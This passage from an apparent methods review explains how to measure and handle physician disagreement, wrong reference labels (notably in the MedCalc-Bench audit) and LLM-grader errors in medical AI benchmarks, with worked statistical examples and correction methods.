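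The *Nature Medicine* comparison of general models with specialist tools shows this pattern. Its *Peer Review File* (2026) reports an alpha of only 0.10 to 0.20 for single answers but fairly strong agreement among twelve clinicians on how the systems ranked. Such a panel can support a claim about which system is better on average, but not a claim that a particular reply was dangerous, and the clinicians' individual votes would make a poor answer key. Averaging also doesn't remove a preference that all the raters share, such as one for long replies.

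### Where HealthBench's physicians disagreed

Statistics like kappa measure the amount of disagreement but not its source. Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the source in HealthBench, where 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements on 29,511 items. Each item was one reply checked against one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the items and marked the criterion as met in 77.0% of judgements. If every item had exactly two judgements, those figures would give a kappa of about 0.36 and a much higher AC1 of about 0.65.

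Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variance in the judgements among its possible sources.

| Source | Share of variance | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are stricter than others |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Replies meet some criteria more often than others |
| Left over | 81.8% | Everything else, including how one physician reads one reply |

The small share for physicians means that a few harsh or lenient doctors did not cause the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual marking patterns, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. A criterion that nearly every reply meets adds to the criterion's share without causing any dispute, so that share can overstate how much disagreement the criterion explains. When Borgohain and Mariathas analysed disagreement itself, the criterion explained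 only 3.6% to 6.9% of it.

The leftover 81.8% of the variance also includes cases where both physicians agreed that one reply was good and another bad, because the calculation had no separate term for the reply. Votes that split on 22.5% of items imply a variance within items of about 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. On that rough estimate, about 60% of the total variance is disagreement over particular items, and about 20% is differences in quality that the physicians agreed on.

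Borgohain and Mariathas tried many explanations for why clinicians disagreed, with little success. No two specialties differed reliably in their disagreement rates. Criteria that called for a value judgement drew slightly more disagreement than factual ones. A program that used features such as reply length could barely predict which items clinicians would disagree on, scoring 0.58 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. A team therefore can't rely on software like this to choose which items to send to a larger panel.

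Missing information was one of the few factors with a clear effect. In a separate exercise, physicians had sorted some of HealthBench's conversations by type of uncertainty, and these conversations account for 8,526 of the items.

| Type of uncertainty in the conversation | Items | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only true medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

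Missing context or unclear wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, roughly doubling the rate. True medical ambiguity barely changed the odds, multiplying them by 1.01. One likely reason is that doctors who know the evidence is unsettled can agree that a good reply should admit it. But when a patient hasn't mentioned her age or her medicines, one doctor may assume a typical patient and another a worrying one.

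Adding the missing facts might not halve the disagreement, because the physicians may have applied different criteria to the unclear conversations, such as whether the reply asks for more information, and those criteria may be harder to judge. The type of uncertainty also explained only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Benchmark builders can still act on missing information. If they completed every case, the benchmark would no longer test whether a model notices a gap, but they can explain in the instructions to raters how a good reply should handle one.

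### What two votes cannot reveal

In HealthBench, 94.1% of items have exactly two raters. When those two disagree, nobody can tell whether more doctors would all have sided with the same one.

Two different situations would fit the HealthBench votes equally well. In one, every item has a clear majority, with 87% of physicians on one side and 13% on the other. Two physicians picked at random would then disagree 2 × 0.87 × 0.13 = 22.6% of the time. In the other, physicians are unanimous on 55% of the items and evenly divided on the other 45%. Random pairs would then disagree on half of the divided items, or 22.5% of all items. A larger panel would settle most disputes in the first situation but almost none in the second. A team could find out which is closer to the truth by having ten physicians judge a random sample of 100 items.

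No physician judged the same item twice, which is a second gap in the data. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore couldn't separate lasting differences of opinion from judgements that would have changed on another day. They cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who re-examined slides with atypia, a borderline finding, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. *CQA-Eval* had raters repeat some of their work and measured how often they agreed with themselves. A benchmark team can do the same by returning ten of every 100 cases to each rater's list a few weeks later.

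### Error to remove or information to keep

On one view, disagreement is measurement error. The reply either met the criterion or didn't, so a split vote means somebody misread something, made a different assumption where information was missing, or was tired. A team that takes this view writes clearer instructions, adds raters and adjudicates disputes. It may also simplify the scale. *CQA-Eval* found that fine distinctions, such as between "agree" and "partially agree", added variation but nothing useful.

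On the other view, disagreement reflects real differences in medical judgment. One doctor sends every patient with a bumped head to hospital, while another accepts a small risk to spare most of them the trip, and both can defend their choice. Replacing their votes with a single answer would then mark a model wrong for giving a defensible minority answer. A team that takes this view keeps the spread of votes and scores the model against it.

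The HealthBench results fit neither view neatly. The effect of missing context supports the first, because a benchmark's builder can fix missing context. But most of the disagreement remained after Borgohain and Mariathas had tested every explanation they had, and it was concentrated on replies of middling quality, where a criterion is neither clearly met nor clearly missed. Part of that concentration is automatic, because a split vote makes a reply look middling. The best evidence would come from having the same doctors judge the same replies again. If they often reverse their verdicts, much of the disagreement is error, but if they stand by them, a team has good reason to preserve the disagreement.

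Either way, disagreement limits how high a score can meaningfully go. Suppose a benchmark asks models for a yes-or-no judgement and its physicians split as often as HealthBench's. A model that always gave the answer most physicians would choose could reach these scores:

| Reference answer | Clear majority on every item | Even split on 45% of items |
|---|---|---|
| One physician's vote | 87% | 77.5% |
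| Majority of three physicians | 95% | 77.5% |

A model could score above these limits only by luck or by having learned the habits of those particular physicians, which is a form of contamination. Adding raters raises the limit only where most physicians would favor the same answer.

The table also shows that a model can score above the rate at which physicians agree with one another, though that rate is often treated as the ceiling. Two random physicians agree on about 77.5% of items in both situations, but where clear majorities exist, a model can match a single physician 87% of the time. A model that scores 85% against one physician's votes has passed the human rate, but it isn't necessarily a better doctor than anyone on the panel. It may just give the usual answer more consistently than any one person does.

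Human agreement is a useful comparison for a model's agreement if the team measures both on the same cases and in the same way. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) scored each of three senior physicians against the other two, with a fourth physician deciding whenever those two disagreed. This gives a range of human results instead of a single number.

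The limit applies to judgements and answer keys more than to rubric scores. A model could in principle earn nearly all the points on HealthBench by writing replies so clear that no physician would dispute them. Disagreement matters more there for the grader, because its verdicts can't match every physician's when the physicians disagree. In *MedKIT* (2026), two clinicians scored 100 answers, and automated judges tended to be further from the clinicians' average when the clinicians' scores were further apart, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.60 on its two tasks. Some of this is unavoidable, because if one clinician gives an answer 2 and the other gives it 4, a judge that agrees exactly with either of them is still one point from the average.

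Benchmark builders can show how disagreement among physicians limits scores by reporting unanimous and divided cases separately. A score close to 100% is a reasonable goal on the unanimous cases, except where the whole panel made the same mistake. On the divided cases, the more informative figures are how often the model's answer matched the majority's and how often no physician had chosen it.

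## Finding and correcting wrong reference answers

Reference answers can be wrong even after clinicians have voted on them, and the benchmark then marks a model's correct answer as wrong. Audits of medical benchmarks have found label errors in a few per cent to more than a quarter of cases. How much these errors matter depends on how common they are and whether the models give the same wrong answers.

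### What label errors do to a score

A model can earn a point by answering correctly where the key is right, or by giving the same wrong answer where the key is wrong. Its measured score is therefore:

score = *a* × (1 − *e*) + *m* × *e*

Here *e* is the share of reference answers that are wrong, *a* is the model's accuracy on cases with a correct reference answer, and *m* is how often the model matches a wrong one. When the answer is a number, such as a risk score, there are many ways to be wrong, so *m* is usually close to zero. If 27% of the reference answers are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 85% scores about 0.85 × 0.73 = 62%, and a model that never made a mistake would score 73%.

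Label errors also shrink the gaps between models' scores. With the same 27% of wrong labels, models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% would score 65.7% and 58.4%. The gap falls from 10 points to 7.3, which is easier to mistake for chance.

The ranking stays the same, apart from chance, as long as all the models match wrong labels equally rarely. It can change when one model shares the key's mistakes, perhaps because it helped to write the key or trained on similar labels. In this invented example, 27 of 100 labels are wrong:

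| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 73 cases with a right label | 62 | 58 |
| Matches the wrong label on the other 27 | 0 | 9 |
| Measured score | 62% | 67% |
| Cases answered correctly in reality | 85 | 76 at most |

Model B ranks first although it is at least nine points worse. Repeating only five of the 27 mistakes would have put it ahead.

### How MedCalc-Bench got its labels

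MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can use a published case report to calculate a medical score, such as the Glasgow Coma Scale, which grades a patient's consciousness. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) audited the benchmark's first release, which has 10,053 training cases and 1,047 test cases.

The benchmark's builders produced the labels in three steps. GPT-3.5 matched each case report with one of 55 medical calculators, GPT-4 extracted the values that the calculator needed, and a script for that calculator computed the score. A model's answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of this label. The builders also reviewed the test cases by hand, but many errors remained.

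One case asks for the anion gap, a measure of unexplained acid in the blood, corrected for the patient's level of the protein albumin. The case report doesn't give an albumin level, and GPT-4 extracted the haemoglobin level, 17.1, in its place. The resulting label was:

(136 − 101 − 5) + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −2.75

The patient's uncorrected gap was 30, which is very high, and their blood was dangerously acidic. A label of −2.75 suggests the opposite. The right answer is that nobody can calculate the corrected gap from this report.

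The other steps also introduced errors. One question applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was dangerously low, and the script for the Glasgow Coma Scale counted one value twice.

### The Stanford audit

The Stanford team did not have enough physician time to check all 1,047 calculations by hand, so it used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to find the labels that most needed physician review.

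The audit began by having a model check the existing labels. The model received the case report, the question, the original label and the values behind it, and could search the web for the calculator's rules. It checked every case five times, and the team flagged a label if the model judged it wrong at least four times. This flagged 279 labels (26.6%) across 40 of the 55 calculators. A physician then picked seven flagged cases from his own field and agreed with the model on all of them.

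In the next phase, Gemini recomputed the scores without seeing the original labels, to avoid anchoring on them. It received only the case report and the question, but could search the web, run code, and answer "unknown". The team again ran it five times and accepted a new label if at least four runs agreed, or if three agreed and another came close. This produced new labels for 887 cases and left 160 unresolved. Of the 887 new labels, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and another 66 were "unknown". Together these 286 cases make up 27.3% of the test set. Ye and colleagues treat that as a minimum because some of the 160 unresolved cases probably have wrong labels too.

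Finally, three physicians worked out the answers to 50 of the most disputed cases, with one physician per case. Their answers agreed with the new label in 37 cases (74%) and with the old label in 10 (20%).

The team also scored the answers of four leading models from February 2026 on the 887 cases, using both the old and the corrected labels. Scores ranged from 62.5% to 69.4% with the old labels and were substantially higher with the corrected ones.

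Developers also train models on benchmark labels, so the team tested how label errors affect training. It used reinforcement learning to train two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the same 4,593 cases, rewarding one for matching the old labels and the other for matching the new ones. On the 50 cases with physicians' answers, both copies started at 28%. The copy trained on the old labels reached 38.4% and the copy trained on the new labels reached 51.9%, a difference of 13.5 points. The team had chosen those 50 cases because the old and new labels differed strongly, so the effect is likely to be smaller elsewhere. The difference was 8.7 points on the 887 test cases and about one point on MedQA and two later versions of MedCalc-Bench.

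### How reliable the audit is

The figure of 20% is easy to misread as the accuracy of the old labels. All 50 cases came from the 286 disputed ones, so it says nothing about the other 601 cases with a new label, where old and new agreed. A rough estimate for all 887 cases has to combine both groups:

| | Cases | Old label right | New label right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels disagree | 286 | 57 (20%) | 212 (74%) |
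| Labels agree | 601 | 601 | 601 |
| Total | 887 | 658 (74%) | 813 (92%) |

This estimate assumes that the 50 cases are typical of the disputed ones and that a label is always right when both sets agree on it. Either assumption could be wrong. The physicians mostly saw large disagreements, and the two sets could share errors because language models helped produce both.

The table also weakens the claim that at least 27% of the labels were wrong. If physicians would accept the old label in a fifth of the disputed cases, about 229 of the 286 were wrong, or 22% of the test set. Part of the difference arises because the physicians' comparison used a looser rule, which allowed whole-number scores below 20 to differ by one point. Errors among the unresolved cases could bring the total back above 27%. The first phase found a similar rate, 26.6%, but this adds little support because the same model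 produced it.

The new labels are better than the old ones, but they are not a gold standard. They differed from the physician's answer in 13 of the 50 cases. The four leading models may score higher against the new labels partly because they share Gemini's mistakes. With only one physician per case, it is impossible to tell how many of the disagreements were the physician's errors.

Some cases had no single right answer. The physicians noted that many reports cover weeks of illness, but the question doesn't specify whether to calculate the score at admission or on the patient's worst day. Guidelines also differ. To compare opioid doses, doctors convert them to an equivalent dose of morphine. For 80 mg of methadone a day, the equivalent is 960 mg under older US guidance, which uses a multiplier of 12, and 376 mg under current guidance, which uses 4.7. Some US states still use the older rule.

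Other audits of the same benchmark reached different totals because they looked for different things. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) reviewed the test cases by hand and asked a clinician to recheck only the questionable ones. They removed 108 of 1,048 cases (about 10%) and treated the remaining labels as valid.

*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) examined the scripts instead and found more than 20 errors. In one script, the misspelling "liver_diease" meant that patients with liver disease got no points for it. Case-by-case review might find that error dozens of times without revealing its cause, whereas correcting the spelling and rerunning the script fixes every affected label. The audit relied heavily on language models and involved no clinician panel. Some of its corrections, such as replacing a liver score with a newer version,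 update the benchmark rather than fix mistakes in it.

### Earlier audits of exam questions

Exam-style benchmarks have simpler faults. Medical students who checked questions for *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) found one that asks which nerve is associated with chewing. The answer key lists the glossopharyngeal nerve, but the correct answer is the trigeminal nerve. A physician who reviewed samples for Warner and colleagues found a question on the angle of a dental blade whose four options were only the letters "A", "B", "C" and "D".

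Google audited MedQA on a much larger scale for *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024). At least three US physicians answered each of the 1,273 test questions, judged the official answer and noted any missing information. The team repeatedly sampled three of these votes per question and counted a fault only if all three agreed. On average, 3.8% of the questions lacked information such as a figure, 2.9% probably had a wrong answer and 0.7% were ambiguous. When a majority was enough, the team discarded up to 20.9% of the questions, so an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing the voting rule.

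Excluding the questions with missing information or a wrong answer raised the score of Google's model only from 91.1% to 91.8%, so the model must have matched the key on roughly 80% of the excluded questions. It may have guessed some answers without the missing figure and memorised others. In multiple choice, *m* can therefore be far from zero, and wrong keys then lower the score much less than they do in MedCalc-Bench.

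If the physicians were right that 2.9% of the reference answers are wrong, and OpenEvidence used the original key, its Darwin must have chosen the wrong option about 37 times to score 100%.

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reports an expert review of MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, cite its estimate that 6.49% of the questions contain errors. Virology was among the five subjects worst affected. Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on all the virology questions but first on those without errors.

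That is a large change, but the ranking covers one subject with many of its questions removed, so a few answers could move a model several places. Another result in the same comparison looks like a mistake. GPT-4's score on human sexuality reportedly fell from 91% to 43% after the faulty questions were removed, which is possible only if at least 84% of the questions were faulty.

Model rankings have been more stable where errors were rarer. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets, none chosen for medicine. Correcting or removing those labels did not change the models' ranking.

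Nananukul and Kejriwal found the same for twelve models on 3,076 questions from MedQA and three other medical benchmarks. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, audited the answer keys of three groups of questions:

| Questions | Audited | Wrong or outdated key | Ambiguous, or another answer defensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models missed | 107 | 19 | 46 |
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 6 | 54 |
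| All twelve models answered correctly | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Removing all 125 flagged questions left the ranking unchanged. The questions that every model missed could not have affected it, because every model lost the same number of points on them. No clinician has reviewed the flags. On 45 of the questions that all twelve models missed, the auditor chose the same answer as most of the models, which could mean that the answer key is wrong or that language models make the same mistake.

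Clinicians can't always determine whether a reference answer is wrong. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), clinicians answered 319 MedQA questions, most of which GPT-4 had got wrong, without seeing the answer key. When a clinician's answer differed from the key, the researchers could not tell whether the key was wrong, the clinician was wrong, or doctors trained in the UK practise differently from the American doctors for whom the exam was written.

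### A routine for maintaining a benchmark

Errors will keep turning up after publication, and guidelines will change, so a benchmark needs someone to maintain it. The simplest measure is a public channel for reporting errors. Each report should include the case number, the proposed answer and the evidence for it. A clinician should decide whether to accept the report without knowing which models' scores would rise, since many reports will come from developers whose models were marked wrong. The benchmark team should publish rejected reports too, with the reasons for rejection.

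Waiting for reports is not enough, because few people complain about questions that their model got right. The team also needs to look for errors, and several signals can guide the search:

- **Unusual response patterns**, such as a question that weak models answer correctly more often than strong ones. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used statistics of this kind on nine benchmarks, and up to 84% of the questions they flagged proved faulty.
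- **Disagreement between a language model and the original rater.** *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) describes 124 such passages from a set of chatbot answers about maternal and mental health. Medical experts who reviewed them confirmed factual errors that the original annotation had missed.
- **Clusters of errors in one type of question.** In *ClinicalBench* (2026), a test based on hospital records, a physician found that none of the audited reference answers about changes in medication was right. The program that produced them had confused drugs ordered in hospital with drugs prescribed at discharge.

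A targeted search finds errors efficiently, but it cannot show how many remain. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), automated signals caught only two to four of nine known flaws among 373 questions. The team should therefore also have clinicians check a random sample of the unflagged cases.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 cases. Automated checks flag 100 reference answers, and clinicians find that 60 of those are wrong. The clinicians then check a random 100 of the other 900 and find three errors, which suggests about 27 among all 900. The estimated error rate is (60 + 27) / 1,000 = 8.7%. Applying the error rate of the flagged cases to the whole benchmark would have given 60%, and counting only the 60 errors found among them would have given 6%.

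The random sample also guards against bias in the corrections. If a team rechecks only the cases that models failed, nearly every correction raises a score, and wrong reference answers that the models matched go uncorrected. A developer that audits only its own model's failures gives that model an extra advantage over its competitors.

The right repair depends on the fault:

| Fault | Repair |
|---|---|
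| Wrong answer | Correct it, then check other cases that used the same rule or script |
| Outdated answer | Replace it and record the date of the new guideline |
| Several defensible answers | Accept all of them, or make the question more specific |
| Missing information | Restore it, or make "cannot be determined" the correct answer |
| Unintelligible question | Remove it |

Ye and colleagues prefer to keep unanswerable cases, with "unknown" as the label, rather than remove them.

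Every set of corrections needs a new version number, and the old version should remain available. A change log should list each altered case with its old answer, new answer and the reason. MedCalc-Bench shows what happens otherwise. Its builders began releasing revised versions in November 2025 with only brief notes, and by Ye and colleagues' estimate, version 1.2 replaced about 70% of the original test cases and annotations. In January 2026 Anthropic published MedCalc-Bench scores for its Claude models without naming the version. Ye and colleagues ran two of the models on both:

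| Model | Anthropic's score | Version 1.0 | Version 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.9% | 50.7% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.4% | 62.6% | 80.5% |

Anthropic probably used version 1.0. Anyone who compared its 54.4% with another company's result on version 1.2 could have mistaken the effect of changes to the test for a difference between the models.

After a correction, the team should rescore old results. This takes little work if it has kept every model's answers, because a program can compare them with the new key without running the models again. The team can then publish the old and new scores side by side. Models have to be run again on new or reworded cases, which may be impossible if a developer has withdrawn a model. The team can still compare old and new models on the cases whose wording has not changed.

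## Checking an automated grader against clinicians

Even if every criterion in a rubric is right, someone has to decide whether each reply meets it. ClinConsensus, the Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria per case, requires 75,000 of these decisions for every model. At 20 seconds each, a physician would need more than 400 hours per model, so most large free-text benchmarks use a language model to grade replies. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* warns that a grader's agreement with experts may vary with the task, the model, the prompt and the criteria. A grader that did well on one benchmark therefore needs to be checked again before it is used on another.

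### Designing the check

To validate a grader, clinicians score a sample of the answers that it has already scored. The sample should include answers from every model in the comparison, because the grader may make more mistakes on some models' answers than on others'. A simple way to do this is to pick cases at random and include every model's answer to each. The clinicians work independently, without seeing the grader's verdict or the name of the model. The team should finish adjusting the grader's prompt beforehand, using different answers, or the check will overstate the grader's accuracy.

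The clinicians and the grader also need the same instructions. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement (kappa 0.852) on replies to patients' real questions about surgery, which the clinicians and the grader sorted into the same four categories.

Suppose clinicians score 200 of one model's answers and compare their verdicts with the grader's:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails |
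|---|---|---|
| **Clinicians accept (140)** | 133 | 7 |
| **Clinicians reject (60)** | 18 | 42 |

The grader agrees with the clinicians on 175 of 200 answers, or 87.5%. Its sensitivity, the share of good answers that it passes, is 133 / 140 = 95%. Its specificity, the share of bad answers that it fails, is only 42 / 60 = 70%. Reporting only the agreement would hide that the grader passes three in ten bad answers. If 95% of a model's answers were good, a grader that passed everything would reach 95% agreement with a specificity of zero.

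A team that has not yet chosen a grader can compare candidates on existing data. *MedVAL-Bench* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2026) provides 840 model-written medical texts in which 12 physicians marked the errors and graded the risk. Some of the errors were deliberately introduced through the prompts, and a grader may find these easier or harder to spot than natural ones, so the team still needs to check its chosen grader on its own benchmark.

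### What published checks found

MedQADE, the German benchmark in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, allows an unusually fair comparison between automated graders and physicians. Its 3,800 questions come from medical students' flashcards, each with one missing term. Five language models filled in the missing terms, and nine automated graders judged all 19,000 answers. Ten physicians all judged the answers to the same 200 questions. For each of the other questions, two physicians judged the answers, and the tenth physician added a vote where those two votes did not decide the verdict.

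On the core, the best grader, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the majority verdict of ten physicians. Each physician's agreement with the majority of the other nine averaged 0.709, slightly above the grader. The grader's 95% interval was 0.619 to 0.754, so it could be somewhat worse or somewhat better than a typical physician. Pairs of physicians averaged only 0.612, but one person's verdict contains more random error than a majority of ten and is therefore harder to agree with. The other eight graders ranged from 0.327 to 0.616. All the graders judged single terms with a reference answer in view, which is much easier than judging a page of advice.

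Most of the graders also abstained far less often than the physicians. Physicians could abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge, and their median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Seven of the nine graders abstained on at most 0.51% of answers, and Gemini 3 Flash never did. Abstaining more doesn't necessarily make a grader better, since Gemma 3 4B abstained most and agreed least with the physicians. But a team can't rely on abstentions to find the answers that need a doctor's review, and could instead send doctors the answers on which two different graders disagree.

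Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to grade open-ended answers from 21 models. Six medical experts checked the grading by judging 200 answers each. The team discarded unclear or outdated questions and all judgements from one outlying expert, which left 743 judgements. Agreement between the experts and the grader, measured by kappa, was 0.649. The experts accepted 220 answers, and the grader accepted 270.

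Those three figures imply that the grader passed about 83 answers that the experts rejected and failed about 33 that they accepted. Its sensitivity was therefore about 85% and its specificity about 84%, and it passed 36% of answers, compared with the experts' 30%. A senior physician who reviewed 74 of the disagreements found some answers with invented medical terms and others with a mistake in unnecessary text. The grader relied more on overlap with the reference answer and often missed such errors.

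The remaining experts agreed with one another far more, with a kappa of 0.921. That figure comes from a small set of control answers and excludes the most unusual expert, so it probably exaggerates the grader's disadvantage. Also, only one of the four models whose answers were checked, PLLuM-12B-instruct, was among the 21 in the benchmark.

The highest agreement in these studies comes from PhysAssistBench, which tests how well models help a doctor by searching records and questioning a simulated patient. Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* that their grader, GPT-5.4 mini, matched human labels on 95.37% of 3,864 rubric items. Eight annotators with a background in AI and language research, not clinicians, provided the labels. All the answers came from GLM-5, one of the strongest of the 14 models tested, so the result gives little evidence of how the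 grader handles a weak model's mistakes.

Du and colleagues don't separate the two kinds of error either. The grader passed GLM-5 on about 70% of the criteria. If all 179 disagreements were criteria that the grader wrongly passed, its specificity would be about 86%.

The rubric items come from 216 sessions of about 18 items each, and a grader that misreads a patient's record is likely to repeat the mistake throughout the session. The reported margin of error, ±0.66 percentage points, doesn't account for this because it treats every item as independent. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between the errors in a session would widen the margin to about 1.1 points. Agreement on GLM-5 would still be high, and the larger uncertainty is about the other 13 models.

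MedHELM, a benchmark suite with a clinician-validated list of tasks, uses a panel of three models to score free text. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared the panel's ratings with those of 20 clinicians, at least two of whom rated each answer. The intraclass correlation was 0.47 between the panel and clinicians and 0.43 between individual clinicians. The paper concludes that the panel agrees with clinicians more than clinicians agree with one another.

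The data are too limited to support that conclusion. The comparison used 56 answers, and the 95% interval for the panel runs from 0.10 to 0.69. The panel did worse than clinicians on notes written from doctor-patient conversations (0.31 against 0.46) but better on answers to patients' questions (0.63 against 0.52). The panel also had an easier target, because Bedi and colleagues compared it with the clinicians' average but compared clinicians with one another individually. BERTScore, a simple measure of similarity to a reference text, reached 0.44 overall. The calculation also first rescaled each rater's scores to remove differences in leniency, so a panel that gave every answer one point too many would have had the same result.

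Zheng and colleagues ran a far larger check on ClinConsensus, comparing their main grader, GPT-5.1, with both of their physician panels on 82,500 decisions about 11 models. The grader marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while the panels marked 51.0% and 54.3%. Combined with the reported macro-F1 scores of 0.779 and 0.738, these rates imply that the grader agreed with the panels on about 90% of the criteria they marked as unmet (specificity) but only 60% to 65% of those they marked as met (sensitivity). This grader was therefore much too strict, unlike the Polish one, which was too lenient.

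GPT-5.1's strictness made it harder for models to earn credit on ClinConsensus. A model had to meet about ten of the 30 criteria to earn any credit, because that was how many the physicians' answers had met. But physicians had graded those answers, while GPT-5.1 graded the models'.

### Correcting a score for the grader's errors

If a team knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can estimate what clinicians would have decided. The grader passes some good answers correctly and some bad ones by mistake:

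observed pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for automated graders:

true pass rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The grader might pass 95% of good answers from both Model A and Model B, but catch 70% of A's bad answers and only 60% of B's because B writes more persuasively.

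| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed pass rate | 80% | 82% |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 95% |
| Specificity | 70% | 60% |
| Calculation | 0.50 / 0.65 | 0.42 / 0.55 |
| Corrected pass rate | 77% | 76% |

The models' order reverses, although a difference of half a point is effectively a tie. If the team had measured specificity only on A's answers and used 70% for both models, B's corrected rate would have been 0.52 / 0.65 = 80%. The correction would have widened B's false lead from two points to three.

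Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, documents a much worse case with real models. On biology questions from a general exam benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the grader, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened this gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval for Gemma's score minus Qwen's that was entirely below zero. The grader barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with sensitivity + specificity − 1 at 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. The correction formula divides by this number, so when it is small, any mistake in the error rates is greatly magnified in the result.

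A score that isn't corrected for the grader's errors can be too high or too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity inflates scores when the true rate of correct answers is below 75% and lowers them when it is above, so weak and strong models look more alike than they are.

The corrected score needs a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the grader's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points, and calculated the interval by simulation. It drew whole papers at random, drew new values for the error rates, applied the formula, and repeated this 10,000 times. The interval was the middle 95% of the results. A medical team can do the same with whole cases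 instead of papers.

### Starting from the clinicians' scores

The correction formula uses clinicians' verdicts only to measure the grader's errors. Those verdicts are also direct evidence about the model, and prediction-powered inference makes use of that. In the version called PPI++, the estimate is:

clinicians' pass rate on the sample + λ × (grader's pass rate on the other answers − grader's pass rate on the sample)

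Suppose clinicians accept 75% of a random sample of 200 answers from model A. The grader passes 78% of the same 200 and 80% of another 1,000 that no clinician has seen. The sample was apparently a little harder than the rest, so the estimate of the clinicians' acceptance rate should rise above 75%. The weight λ, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible, determines how much it rises. Here λ is about 0.6, so the estimate is 75% + 0.6 × (80% − 78%) = 76.2%.

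With this grader and these numbers, the approximate 95% margins are:

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Clinicians' 200 verdicts alone | ±6.0 points |
| Correction formula | ±7.2 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.7 points |

The correction formula does worse here than ignoring the grader, partly because only 50 of the 200 answers are bad, too few to measure specificity well. PPI++ benefits from the grader while depending on it less. As a grader gets worse, λ shrinks towards zero and the estimate approaches the one from the clinicians' verdicts alone. PPI++ is also more general, because it works for ratings from 1 to 5 as well as for pass or fail.

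Prediction-powered inference requires clinicians to score a sample of each model's answers. With the correction formula, a team could in principle measure the grader's errors once and apply the same correction to every model, but Fiedler's example shows that this can give badly wrong results. Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference can be biased when the scored answers differ systematically from the rest, for example if clinicians scored only short cases. The correction formula remains valid in that situation as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. Having clinicians score a random sample of each model's answers avoids both problems.

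Neither method gives reliable results when the grader is very poor. In the biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true lead of 4.8. Fiedler advises teams to publish the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and to make weaker claims when the grader does badly.

### A grader's own family

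Many benchmarks use a grader that is also one of the models under test, or a close relative of one. Such a grader may show self-preference, the tendency to score its own answers, or those of related models, too generously. MedQADE tested for this by comparing each grader's verdicts on its own answers with the verdicts of graders from other model families on the same answers. Four of the five models passed their own answers more often than the other graders did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, was 4.4 points stricter. In five of six comparisons, graders were also more generous to another model from their own family.

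These gaps are larger than the differences between many leading models, but self-preference may explain only part of them. A grader that is lenient with all answers will also be lenient with its own. If it passes its own answers 12 percentage points more often than outside graders do, and other models' answers nine points more often, only the remaining three points reflect self-preference. A team can calculate this by running the same comparison on other models' answers or, better, by measuring the grader's errors against clinicians' grades and comparing the error rates across models.

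*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* tested whether its grader had a similar bias, favoring AI answers over human ones. A physician who did not know whether each diagnosis came from the AI agent or a human checked 200 of the grader's verdicts and agreed with 96.5%. Among the 37 patients with a diagnosis from each source, the test found no bias in either direction. The blinding was sound, but the test had almost no chance of finding a bias. At a 3.5% error rate, we would expect the grader to be wrong about one source and right about the other for only two or three patients. The test needs at least six such patients, all in the same direction, to reach significance.

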